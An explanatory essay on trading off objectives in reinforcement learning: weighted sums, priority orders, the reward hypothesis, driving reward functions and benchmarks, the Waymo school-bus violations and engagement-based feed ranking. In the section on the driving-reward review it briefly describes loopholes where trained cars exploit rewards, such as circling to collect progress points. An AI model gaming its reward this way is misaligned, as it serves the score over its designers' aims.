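With a safety threshold, a small difference in safety can decide the ranking. A policy that scores (3.9, 10) for safety and speed falls below the threshold and loses to C, although it is barely less safe and much faster. Above the threshold, extra safety doesn't affect the ranking, so (4, 4.1) beats (10, 4). If no policy meets the threshold, the rule doesn't select one.

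The designer must also say whether the threshold applies to every ride or to the average. Suppose the company uses A on 40% of rides and B on 60%. The average score is (4, 6), which meets a safety threshold of 4 and is faster than C, but the safety score is 0 on the 60% of rides that use B.

### Priority orders

In a priority order, the company compares safety first and looks at speed only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then the second. Policy x beats policy y if:

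safety(x) > safety(y), or safety(x) = safety(y) and speed(x) > speed(y)

The designer supplies only the order of the attributes, and units make no difference. A wins, but it would also beat a policy that scored 9.99 on safety and 10 on speed. When safety is measured finely, exact ties almost never happen, so speed rarely matters and small measurement errors can decide the result.

One remedy is to count safety only up to a cap. With a cap of 4, policies A and C tie on safety, and C wins on speed. This gives the same result as a threshold of 4, except that when every policy scores below 4, the company still gets the safest one.

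A weighted sum can imitate a priority order if scores come in steps. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes a search agent that earns between 0 and 1 for how well its answer matches the correct one, plus a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in finding the right information. A fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. The priority is incomplete, though, because an answer scoring 0.6 with the full bonus outranks one scoring 0.8 with none. The researchers tried several bonus sizes on 3,840 saved runs and counted how often the bonus reversed the ranking of two answers, to help choose its size.

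When safety can take any value in a continuous range, no single numerical measure can rank policies strictly by safety first and speed second. At each safety level, the fastest policy must score higher than the slowest, which leaves a gap between their scores. The gaps for different safety levels cannot overlap, and each contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as safety levels. That is impossible, because a continuous range contains more points than there are fractions.

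### Non-linear utility functions

A utility function combines all the scores into one number, and it does not have to be a weighted sum. If the company multiplies safety by speed, A and B score 0 and C scores 16. The designer has to specify the whole function, including how much a point of safety is worth at each level of speed.

Another option is to measure how far each policy falls short of an ideal. The Tchebycheff function, named after a Russian mathematician, is based on the largest weighted shortfall:

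U = −max(w₁ × |p₁ − safety|, w₂ × |p₂ − speed|)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the ideal scores. If both are 10 and the weights are equal, C scores −3, while A and B score −5. Roijers and colleagues add a small term to break ties, and report that every policy on the Pareto front then wins under some choice of weights. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation tasks, gives some evidence that this helps in practice. On fronts with deep dents, where weighted sums do badly, a smoothed version of the function was the most robust method tested. But the function needs an ideal point, which the researchers didn't know in advance and had to estimate during training.

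Non-linear functions also make learning harder. Suppose utility is the smaller of two running totals, and an agent must choose between a reward of (4, 4) and a reward of (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), it should take (4, 4), which brings the smaller total to 7 instead of 3. If it has collected (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which brings the smaller total to 5 instead of 4. The right action depends on what the agent has already collected, so it has to keep track of its totals. Standard learning algorithms, which assume that rewards add up from step to step, don't work here without those totals.

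### Is a coin toss as good as C?

If the company tosses a coin before each ride to choose between A and B, the scores average (5, 5), which beats C on both attributes. Whether the toss is really better depends on when the company applies its utility function. It can average the scores and then calculate the utility, or calculate the utility of each ride and then take the average:

utility of the average outcome = u(E[G])

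average utility of outcomes = E[u(G)]

Here G is the pair of scores from one ride. The table shows the results for four utility functions.

| Utility function | A or B | C | Coin toss, utility of the average | Coin toss, average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Safety × speed | 0 | 16 | 25 | 0 |
| Smaller of the two | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| √safety + √speed | 3.16 | 4 | 4.47 | 3.16 |

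With a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the company averages over runs before or after combining the goals. With the other three functions, the toss beats C if the company averages first and loses to C if it averages last. If the company uses the measure J(π) = E[G(τ)], where G is a single number for each run, it is averaging last.

Roijers and colleagues recommend averaging the results for each goal before combining the goals if the policy will run many times and the results accumulate, for example because the same person uses it each time. They recommend combining the goals within each run and then averaging if the policy will run only a few times or if each run affects a different person. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter who cares about the average if her employer is flexible, because early days make up for late ones, but cares about each journey if she pays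 a fine every time she is late.

A taxi company's fuel bill adds up over thousands of rides, so the average is what matters for fuel. But each passenger experiences only their own ride. Half of them would get a safety score of 0, and someone else's safe ride would not make up for that. On this view, the toss is a poor substitute for C.

The case against the toss is weaker if the safety score is a probability, such as the chance of finishing a ride without a crash. Every passenger would be safer before the coin lands than with C, and the fleet would have fewer crashes overall. A critic could still object that the company knowingly sends half its passengers out under its most dangerous policy. Alternating between A and B would avoid the randomness but not this objection. In other settings, the randomness is itself a problem. Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object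 to a random choice of medicine, and that nobody should run a dam with a policy that has some chance of flooding a town.

The coin toss also explains an apparent contradiction in recent research. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that weighted sums can reach any point on the Pareto front, while *GraphAllocBench* reports that they fail on some fronts. The proof concerns average scores and requires the set of achievable averages to be convex (to have no dents). Allowing random mixtures makes the set convex, and C then drops off the front because the toss dominates it. At equal weights, however, A, B and the toss all score 5, so a weighted sum gives no reason to choose the toss. A non-linear function of the averages can rank the toss higher. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026)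 proves that with K objectives, the best policy is a mixture of at most K deterministic policies.

Some problems need both kinds of average at once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes three workers who share three jobs involving toxic substances. Harm rises steeply at around 25 units of exposure in a day and again at around 400 in a month. The most skilled worker takes in about 17.5 units a day on the most toxic job, and the next most skilled takes in 28. Everyone stays below 25 a day only if the most skilled worker always does that job, but she would then take in about 525 over 30 days. Scheduling by daily exposure alone harms her over the month, while scheduling by monthly totals alone may harm somebody else in a day. Mertens and colleagues argue that existing methods each handle one timescale and that researchers need new ones that handle several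 together.

### When attributes can simply be added

Designers like additive utility functions, in which each attribute contributes separately:

u(safety, speed) = u₁(safety) + u₂(speed)

A weighted sum is the simplest case, but u₁ and u₂ can also be nonlinear. The sum of square roots in the table is additive, and it ranks C above A and B because the first few points of each attribute are worth more than the last few.

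Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* gives the condition for using such a function, called additive independence. A person's preferences between gambles must depend only on the chances of each score on each attribute taken separately, and never on how the scores are combined. Consider two gambles:

- a 50% chance of (10, 10) and a 50% chance of (0, 0)
- a 50% chance of (10, 0) and a 50% chance of (0, 10)

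In both gambles, safety is equally likely to be 10 or 0, and so is speed, so anyone with an additive utility function must be indifferent between them. Someone who thinks a fast ride is worthless unless it is safe will prefer the top gamble, and someone who wants to be sure of at least one good thing will prefer the bottom one. No additive function fits either person's preferences, whatever weights or curves the designer chooses.

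The condition is plausible for attributes that don't affect each other's value, such as fuel costs and parking fees. It is less plausible when one attribute makes another more valuable or can replace it. Before fitting any weights, a designer can test the condition by asking the people concerned to choose between gambles like these.

### Choosing from the front directly

People often find it easier to choose between real options than to state weights in advance. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a planned railway line that would make transport more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. An economist could estimate the value of the view from house prices, but a committee might find it more natural to choose among the possible plans. Software can support this by computing a set of good policies and showing each one's scores. Hayes and colleagues add that this leaves the decision with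 the people responsible for it, such as a government, rather than the engineers who would otherwise set the weights.

Separate scores also make it easier to find mistakes. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. With a single score, its owner might learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points lower. With separate scores, the owner might learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then check whether the estimate was wrong or whether the robot put too much weight on a harmless bump.

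Some recent systems prepare policies for many weightings in advance. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) does this for trucks, with weights on safety, time and energy. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also uses weighted sums and notes that they recover the whole front when it is convex, meaning it has no dents. A set of policies built from weighted sums won't include one like C, even if a user would have chosen it.

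### Can one number express every goal?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, a single number at each step. It argues that this reward can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and a taste for or against risk. It treats multi-objective learning as a specialised problem and says that a solution to the general problem will also solve the special cases.

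Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough*, contrary to Silver and colleagues, that a list of rewards is more general than a single reward. A single reward is a list with one entry, so methods for lists also handle single rewards, but the reverse is not true. They also point out that weighted sums miss some policies and that no single number can represent priority orders. Their more practical argument is that goals change. An agent that has learned about safety and speed separately can adapt almost at once when the weights change, while an agent that has seen only the total has to learn again.

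The argument about lists is correct, but it doesn't settle the dispute. An agent with a list of rewards still has to choose one action, so it needs some way to rank its options, and a single number might be able to express that ranking. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* proves exactly when it can. The designer's preferences between possible histories, and between gambles on them, must meet five conditions:

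- Completeness: of any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
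- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. They hold if and only if there is a utility for each whole history such that the designer always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. With the fifth, that utility can be built up from rewards that each depend only on a single step:

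u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is a step, h is the rest of the history and r(t) is the reward for the step.

Several of the company's possible rules break these conditions. A strict priority for safety breaks continuity. Under that rule, a policy that scored (10, 10) would be better than A, and A is better than C. But a gamble between (10, 10) and C is worse than A, even if the chance of C is one in a million.

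Requiring an average safety of at least 4 breaks independence. C ranks above B because B fails the threshold. If the company mixes each equally with A, C's mixture averages 7 for safety and 2 for speed, while B's averages 5 for both. Both mixtures meet the threshold, so B's ranks higher because it is faster. Ranking options by the utility of their average outcome can also break independence. If utility is safety times speed, A and B both score 0, but an equal mixture of them scores 25.

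Average utility meets the first four conditions, even with a non-linear function, but it can break the fifth. For example, the preference of the agent with two running totals between (4, 4) and (0, 5) depends on what it has already collected. The solution is to make the reward at each step equal to the change in the utility of the agent's whole history. This reward is still a single number, but calculating it requires a record of the past. Silver and colleagues are therefore right that one number can express far more than a weighted sum if the reward can depend on history, but Vamplew and colleagues are right that even then it cannot express strict priorities.

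*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) studies the narrower case in which the reward can depend only on the current state and action. Such a reward cannot express, for example, the task of taking different actions in two states when it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that check whether such a reward exists for a given task and construct one if it does.

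The proof in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* doesn't establish whether a goal that breaks one of its conditions is unreasonable. Continuity is easy to defend on practical grounds. A passenger who refused to trade any safety for any amount of speed would never get into a taxi, so few people who say "safety first" mean it strictly. Independence is harder to defend as a requirement on public rules. A cap on a taxi fleet's average emissions breaks it in the same way as the safety threshold, but may still be sensible.

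Completeness may be the hardest condition to meet. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must deny that any goals are incomparable or lack a common measure. If a committee can't agree how many minutes of delay a spoiled view is worth, it has no complete ranking for a reward function to express.

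## Trade-offs in driving

A reward function for a self-driving car assigns one number to arriving and another to crashing, and together these numbers determine how much risk the car should take to complete a trip. Designers often choose them without calculating that risk. In 2021, Knox and colleagues calculated it for reward functions from published research and found that most of those they could test scored a trip that ended in a crash higher than leaving the car parked.

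### Eight checks on a reward function

The review covered 19 papers, published between 2017 and 2020, that trained driving agents by reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues studied ten closely. Only one gave its reward function, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions in full, so they had to write to the researchers behind the other nine. They then applied eight sanity checks. A reward function that fails any of the top four in the table has a fault, while failing one of the others is a warning.

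| Check | Sign of trouble | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe hints | Points for behaviour, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 papers gave such points |
| Preference order | A trip that everyone would call worse scores higher | 7 of the 9 papers that allowed a test |
| Indifference point | Driving scores better than parking at a crash rate people would never accept | All 9 |
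| Loopholes | The trained car keeps doing something undesirable because it earns points, such as circling to collect rewards for progress | No disasters; one racing car stuck to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something people care about, such as a jolting ride | No count |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts one outcome twice, as when repair costs overlap with a collision penalty | No count |
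| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the trained car behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the problem the agent had to solve | 9 of 10 papers |

The review probably found no disastrous loopholes because designers had already noticed them through trial and error and changed the reward. But a reward adjusted this way suits one learning algorithm in one simulator, and nobody knows what it will do elsewhere. Knox and colleagues accept the practice when designers learn something about what they want by watching the car and change the reward only to reflect what they learned.

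### A crash or a parked car

Knox and colleagues checked the preference order of the nine reward functions by comparing two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. They presumed that any reasonable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine functions scored the crash higher. One of the seven came from a racing video game, which the researchers say should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

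The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, penalises crashes very little relative to progress. It gives one point for each metre of progress and, by Knox and colleagues' account, subtracts only 0.00002 points for total collision damage, the same amount a car earns by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. They estimate that on a 1 km route, a car scores 1,003 points for arriving, 501 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked.

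Another of the papers gave a car points for its speed every tenth of a second, 60 points each time at 60 km/h. The car lost 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, which is less than it earned in a fifth of a second at that speed. The crash also ended the run, so the car lost whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route.

That loss matters because all nine functions scored a safe arrival above a crash, so none of them would favour crashing if the car could always arrive safely. The fault would show when a safe arrival was unlikely. In thick fog, for example, a sensible driver stays at home, but these functions would score setting off higher.

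### How much risk a reward function accepts

The two remaining functions scored the parked car above the crash, but that alone doesn't make them cautious. Any reward function that ranks a crash below parking and parking below arrival has an indifference point, a success rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. If p is the chance of arriving safely, the indifference point is where:

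G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose arriving earns 100 points, crashing costs 50 and staying parked earns 0:

0 = 100p − 50(1 − p)

p = 1/3

Driving therefore beats parking as soon as more than one trip in three succeeds. To turn this into a crash rate, Knox and colleagues assume that crashes happen halfway. If each trip is 10 km long, three trips at the indifference point consist of one full trip of 10 km and two crashes after 5 km each. The car drives 20 km and crashes twice, which is one crash per 10 km. In general:

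km per crash = (p ÷ (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The designer can also start from an acceptable crash rate and work backwards to the penalty. To average a million kilometres per crash on 10 km trips, the car must complete about 100,000 trips for each crash (p ÷ (1 − p) = 99,999.5). The penalty has to cancel out the 100 points from each of those trips, so it must be 100 × 99,999.5, or about 10 million. That is 200,000 times the original penalty of 50.

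The two functions that passed the previous check have indifference points of 0.11 km and 1.02 km per crash. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers by multiplying the crash rate of American drivers that age by 37, an estimate of the effect of being over the legal alcohol limit. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers would still count as acceptable under the stricter function.

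The stricter function came from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and its collision penalty looks severe. At the car's average speed, a crash costs about 2,326 points. But every tenth of a second costs 0.1 points, so a car that stands still until the two-minute limit loses 120, while a successful trip loses only about 31. Driving is therefore worth 89 points more than parking when it succeeds and about 2,222 less when it fails, and 25 successes make up for one crash. Since each trip was only about 40 metres long, 25 of them come to a kilometre. (Knox and colleagues' appendix prints a total of −516 for the crashing trip, but the indifference point they report matches the −2,342 that the reward function gives.)

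These estimates are rough. Knox and colleagues had to assume some trip lengths, and for LeTS-Drive they treated a timeout as the end of the trip, which it wasn't. They also left out discounting, though nearly all the papers used it in training. But no plausible correction would close a 2,000-fold gap. A stronger defence of the low penalties is that these cars drove only in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody and a low penalty lets the agent learn from its mistakes. That is a good reason to use a low penalty in training, but not to report the resulting score as a measure of good driving.

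Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money, so that the weights come from what people will pay instead of from trial and error. The US Department of Transportation already does this for deaths. In 2020 it used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life, a figure for pricing small reductions in the risk of death. At the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, eliminating that risk would be worth about 13 cents a mile. Money also makes penalties easier to interpret. If arriving is worth $20 to a passenger and earns the car 100 points, a 10-million-point penalty for a crash is equivalent to $2 million. A single penalty for all crashes can't be right, because that amount is far too high for a dented bumper and less than a fifth of the official value of a death.

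Other attributes are harder to weigh. Suppose the car earns points for the share of the route it completes. A taxi that always stops halfway would then score the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would rather have the taxi that cancels. Being stranded halfway may be worse than never setting off, and how much worse depends on whether the passenger was going out for urgent medicine or a snack.

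### Would a large penalty stop the car from moving?

The usual objection to a 10-million-point penalty for crashing is that the car would learn never to move. A beginner that crashed on one trip in ten would lose about a million points per trip on average, while a parked car would lose none. The learning algorithm would correctly settle on parking, and the car would never get the practice it needed to become safe.

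Something like this does happen. *DriveMind* (2025) compares its own method with several earlier ones. Two of these used only a 1-point penalty for collisions, and both produced cars that barely moved. Since those cars earned nothing for arriving, no policy could score higher than staying parked, however small the penalty, so this is weak evidence for the objection. A third method is closer to the case in dispute because it combined rewards for driving with large safety penalties. Its cars gave a comfortable ride but were often too cautious.

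Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or add hints by a method that provably leaves the best policies unchanged. Designers can also start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Knox and colleagues add that a penalty lenient enough for a beginner will be too lenient for a good driver, so any leniency should be part of the training schedule, while the true reward stays fixed. This seems right as an account of what the measure should be, but they left it to future research to show whether the approach works in practice.

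A very large penalty also makes a car's average score hard to estimate from tests. Imagine a car that arrives safely except for one crash every 200,000 trips. With 100 points for arriving and a penalty of 10 million for crashing, its true average is about 50 points per trip, so it should drive. In a test of 10,000 trips, the car has a 95% chance of not crashing, which would give an average of 100. If it crashed once, the average would be about −900. The test would almost never give a figure close to the true average, so the designers would need another way to estimate the risk of a crash.

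### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use rewards like those in the review. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 50 for a collision, the same numbers as in the example above. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If those were the only rewards, driving would score higher than parking as long as the car hit no more than one pedestrian per 1.1 trip lengths. But both papers also give rewards at each step, which would change that threshold, and both control risk partly by means outside the reward function, so these numbers alone don't show how cautious the trained cars are.

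Reward functions also still include hints about behaviour. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises distance from the centre of the lane, as at least four of the papers in the 2021 review did. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which surveys work in the CARLA simulator, lists a reward term that gives a small bonus for every time step without a collision, so a parked car would receive the bonus indefinitely.

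Some of these agents are meant only for simulation. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes simulated drivers trained alongside copies of themselves. Each driver earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision, and the run continues after a crash. A driver that hits one car and then reaches its goal therefore scores 0.25 points more than one that never moves.

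*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, 2026) varies the trade-off to fill the simulator with different kinds of driver. The agent's collision penalty is C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1 that the agent receives as an input. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25 points. In a collision at 10 metres per second, a driver with C = 1 loses as many points as it earns from eight waypoints, while a driver with C = 0.1 loses less than it earns from one. A reward function that encourages reckless driving is useful in this simulator but would be a terrible standard for a taxi.

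*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies the parts of its reward instead of adding them. At each step, it multiplies the car's progress by factors for things like speed, lane position and comfort. The comfort factor ranges from 0.5 to 1 and the others from 0.1 to 1, so bad driving shrinks the reward for progress but can't make it negative. Separate penalties apply when the car nearly leaves the road or nearly collides. A crash, or leaving the road by more than half a metre, replaces the whole score for that 3.2-second stretch with −5. The car also loses credit for what it could have earned later, so a crash lowers its total by more than 5 points.

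### How planning benchmarks score a drive

Researchers who want to compare driving systems usually report a benchmark score rather than the reward. A leading benchmark is NAVSIM, which takes recorded scenes from real roads and scores the path that a system plans through each. Papers were still reporting its original score, the Predictive Driver Model Score or PDMS, in October 2026, among them *MORE* (2026):

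PDMS = NC × DAC × (5EP + 5TTC + 2C) ÷ 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area, EP measures progress, TTC measures whether the car avoids coming too close to a collision, and C measures comfort. Each ranges from 0 to 1. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that a zero on any multiplied term makes the whole score zero, whereas a high value on one added term can make up for a low value on another. nuPlan, an older benchmark, combines multiplied and averaged terms in the same way.

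| Planned path | NC × DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drive | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Fast drive, too close to another car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Standing still on a clear road | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Crash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

PDMS improves on most of the reward functions in the 2021 review because it scores standing still above crashing. But it does badly on the indifference test. A perfect drive scores 1, a crash scores 0 and standing still scores 7/12, so a system that drove perfectly in seven scenes and crashed in five would have the same average as one that never moved.

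A crash sets the score to zero for one scene only, and researchers then average over scenes, so a system that sometimes crashes can outrank one that never does. Suppose one system never crashes and averages 0.90. Another crashes in 2% of scenes and scores 0.95 in the rest, so it ranks higher with an average of 0.931. Anyone who wants a crash to rule out a system has to look at the collision figures separately.

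NAVSIM's second version adds traffic lights and driving direction to the multiplied terms, and lane keeping and a further comfort measure to the averaged ones. It also gives a planned path full marks on any rule that the human driver in the recording broke, even if the path breaks it too, according to the formula in *CLOVER* (2026). This avoids penalising a car for crossing a line to get round a parked lorry, as the human did. But the car also loses no marks for repeating the human driver's mistakes.

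The simulation is also limited because, in the original version, the other vehicles replay their recorded movements and don't react to the car. If the planned path cuts in front of another vehicle, that vehicle won't brake or swerve.

NAVSIM's score can also penalize good human driving. *DriveCritic* (2025) found that the trained operators in NAVSIM's recordings scored close to a perfect 1 on collisions, traffic lights and the other safety terms, but lower on progress and lane keeping. In many of the low-scoring scenes, they had slowed down out of caution or moved over within the lane for a good reason. The benchmark measures progress against a computer planner that doesn't account for such context, so drivers lose points for sensible caution. *DriveCritic* proposes judging these cases with an AI model that can interpret images, using human preferences as the standard. This could capture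 context that a formula misses, though the model's judgements would also need testing.

### Rulebooks

Weights and multipliers both require designers to decide how many points each rule is worth. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed ranking the rules by priority instead. Each rule has a score for how badly a trajectory breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. Trajectory A is at least as good as trajectory B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B, there is a higher-priority rule that B breaks more badly than A.

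Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car that is too close to stop. The car can brake in its lane, swerve left across a solid line into an empty lane, or swerve right into a parked car. The rulebook has three rules, in order of priority.

| Rule | Brake | Swerve left | Swerve right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Don't hit people (impact speed, m/s) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Don't hit vehicles (impact speed, m/s) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
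| 3. Don't cross a solid line (metres over) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Braking ranks last under rule 1 because it is the only option that hits the cyclist, even though it complies with the other two rules. The two swerves tie on rule 1, so rule 2 decides between them, and swerving left wins because it hits nothing. Swerving left is the only option that crosses the line, but rule 3 has the lowest priority and can't change the result.

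With a rulebook, designers don't have to decide how many metres over the line are as bad as an injured cyclist, or rank every pair of rules. If they leave two rules unranked, and each of two trajectories is better on one of them, the rulebook may not determine which trajectory is better. Regulators in different countries could then settle the matter differently. Leaving rules unranked is more honest than inventing a weight, but the car still needs some way to choose in such cases.

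A rulebook can also produce the car that never moves. If the top rule scores the probability of hitting somebody, staying parked beats every drive, because every drive carries some risk. A cap on the safety score would solve this, but to choose the cap, designers would have to make the same judgement about acceptable risk that the indifference test is meant to reveal.

### Robotaxis and school buses

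In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children. Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly broke this law in 2025 and 2026, even though they crash far less often than human drivers.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. The robotaxi stopped for the bus but then drove around its front, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

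In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a conflict between two aims. Its cars had long had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and started the car moving again. Waymo updated its whole fleet between November 5 and 17, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

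Waymo doesn't say that it uses a rulebook, but the fix amounts to a change of priority. The software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus. A ranking alone would not have been enough, because the car also has to detect that the bus is loading children.

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a robotaxi in Austin passed a school bus that was loading students, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still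 out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four before the robotaxi and one after it, and nobody crashed.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and nothing in its account suggests that the car passed the bus because of how Waymo measures performance. Who gets the blame depends on what the agent includes. The software might get credit for stopping and asking if it is measured alone, but a measure of the whole taxi service would count a failure, since the remote assistant is part of the service. The children at the bus stop face the same danger either way.

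A crash rate doesn't include the times a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. By mid-January, the Austin school district had counted 24 such violations by Waymo cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports that children were visible in the video of seven of the first 22. If each of the 24 had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a child, the chance of no crash in any of them would still have been 99.8%. A danger like this can continue for years before it shows up in a count of crashes.

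Waymo responded with crash figures when asked about its cars illegally passing school buses. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, its chief safety officer says the cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but acknowledges that their behaviour should be better. The school district had reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district wanted Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but the company refused.

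The figure is relevant to whether robotaxis make the streets safer overall. Waymo could have kept its cars away from stopped school buses for a few hours a day and maintained its low crash rate everywhere else, so a city doesn't have to choose between robotaxis that sometimes pass those buses and human drivers who injure many more people. If those were the only options, it might reasonably choose the robotaxis.

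It is hard to tell whether robotaxis are worse than people at this task. Austin recorded thousands of violations in the same school year, and School Bus Fleet reports that the vast majority involved human drivers. But human drivers also make up nearly all the traffic, so these counts are weak evidence about which kind of driver is worse. Waymo said after its update that its cars did better than people around school buses. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that they did perhaps ten times worse, though he calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. Settling the question would require data on how often each kind of driver meets a stopped bus and what share of those encounters end in a violation.

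The software update may not have solved the problem. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, in The Straits Times, reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the company said the update was complete. It also mentions a separate investigation of a January collision that a crash count would include, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

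Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Citations can reveal conduct that crash rates miss, but only if somebody records the violation. Koopman points out that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching.

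## Trade-offs in recommendation

A social media platform records almost everything its users do on it but rarely learns whether they were glad they did it. Most platforms therefore rank posts by engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Engagement can conflict with what users say they want, and either can conflict with the interests of other people, for example when a feed makes supporters of rival parties dislike each other more.

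### How a platform ranks a feed

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, Twitter (now X) has about 42 million daily users, who write some 400 million posts a day but each read only a few hundred. The platform removes clearly illegal posts, picks candidate posts for each user and ranks them into a timeline, with advertisements in between.

To rank the candidates, a platform typically predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each post. It then combines the probabilities in a weighted sum, like the taxi company's:

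score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(reply)

Somebody has to decide how many likes a reply is worth. In the example below, clicks and likes each have a weight of 1, and only the weight on replies changes.

| Post | Click | Like | Reply | Score if replies count 2 | Score if replies count 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 10% | 20% | 1% | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Insult aimed at a politician | 15% | 6% | 4% | 0.29 | 0.41 |

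The insult ranks above the photo only when the weight on replies is above 3. An engineer who raised the weight to encourage conversation would promote the insult, because the formula counts an angry reply the same as a friendly one.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* reports that X's feed amplifies engaging posts that conflict with many users' values, especially Democrats' values. Democrats may reply to such posts to argue with them, and the algorithm may then learn from the replies to show Democrats more of these posts. The researchers note that nobody has yet tested this explanation with an experiment.

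### Why platforms use engagement

Engagement data are plentiful and arrive within seconds, so a platform can quickly compare two versions of a feed. Engagement is also tied to revenue, since a platform that sells advertising can show more ads to people who stay longer.

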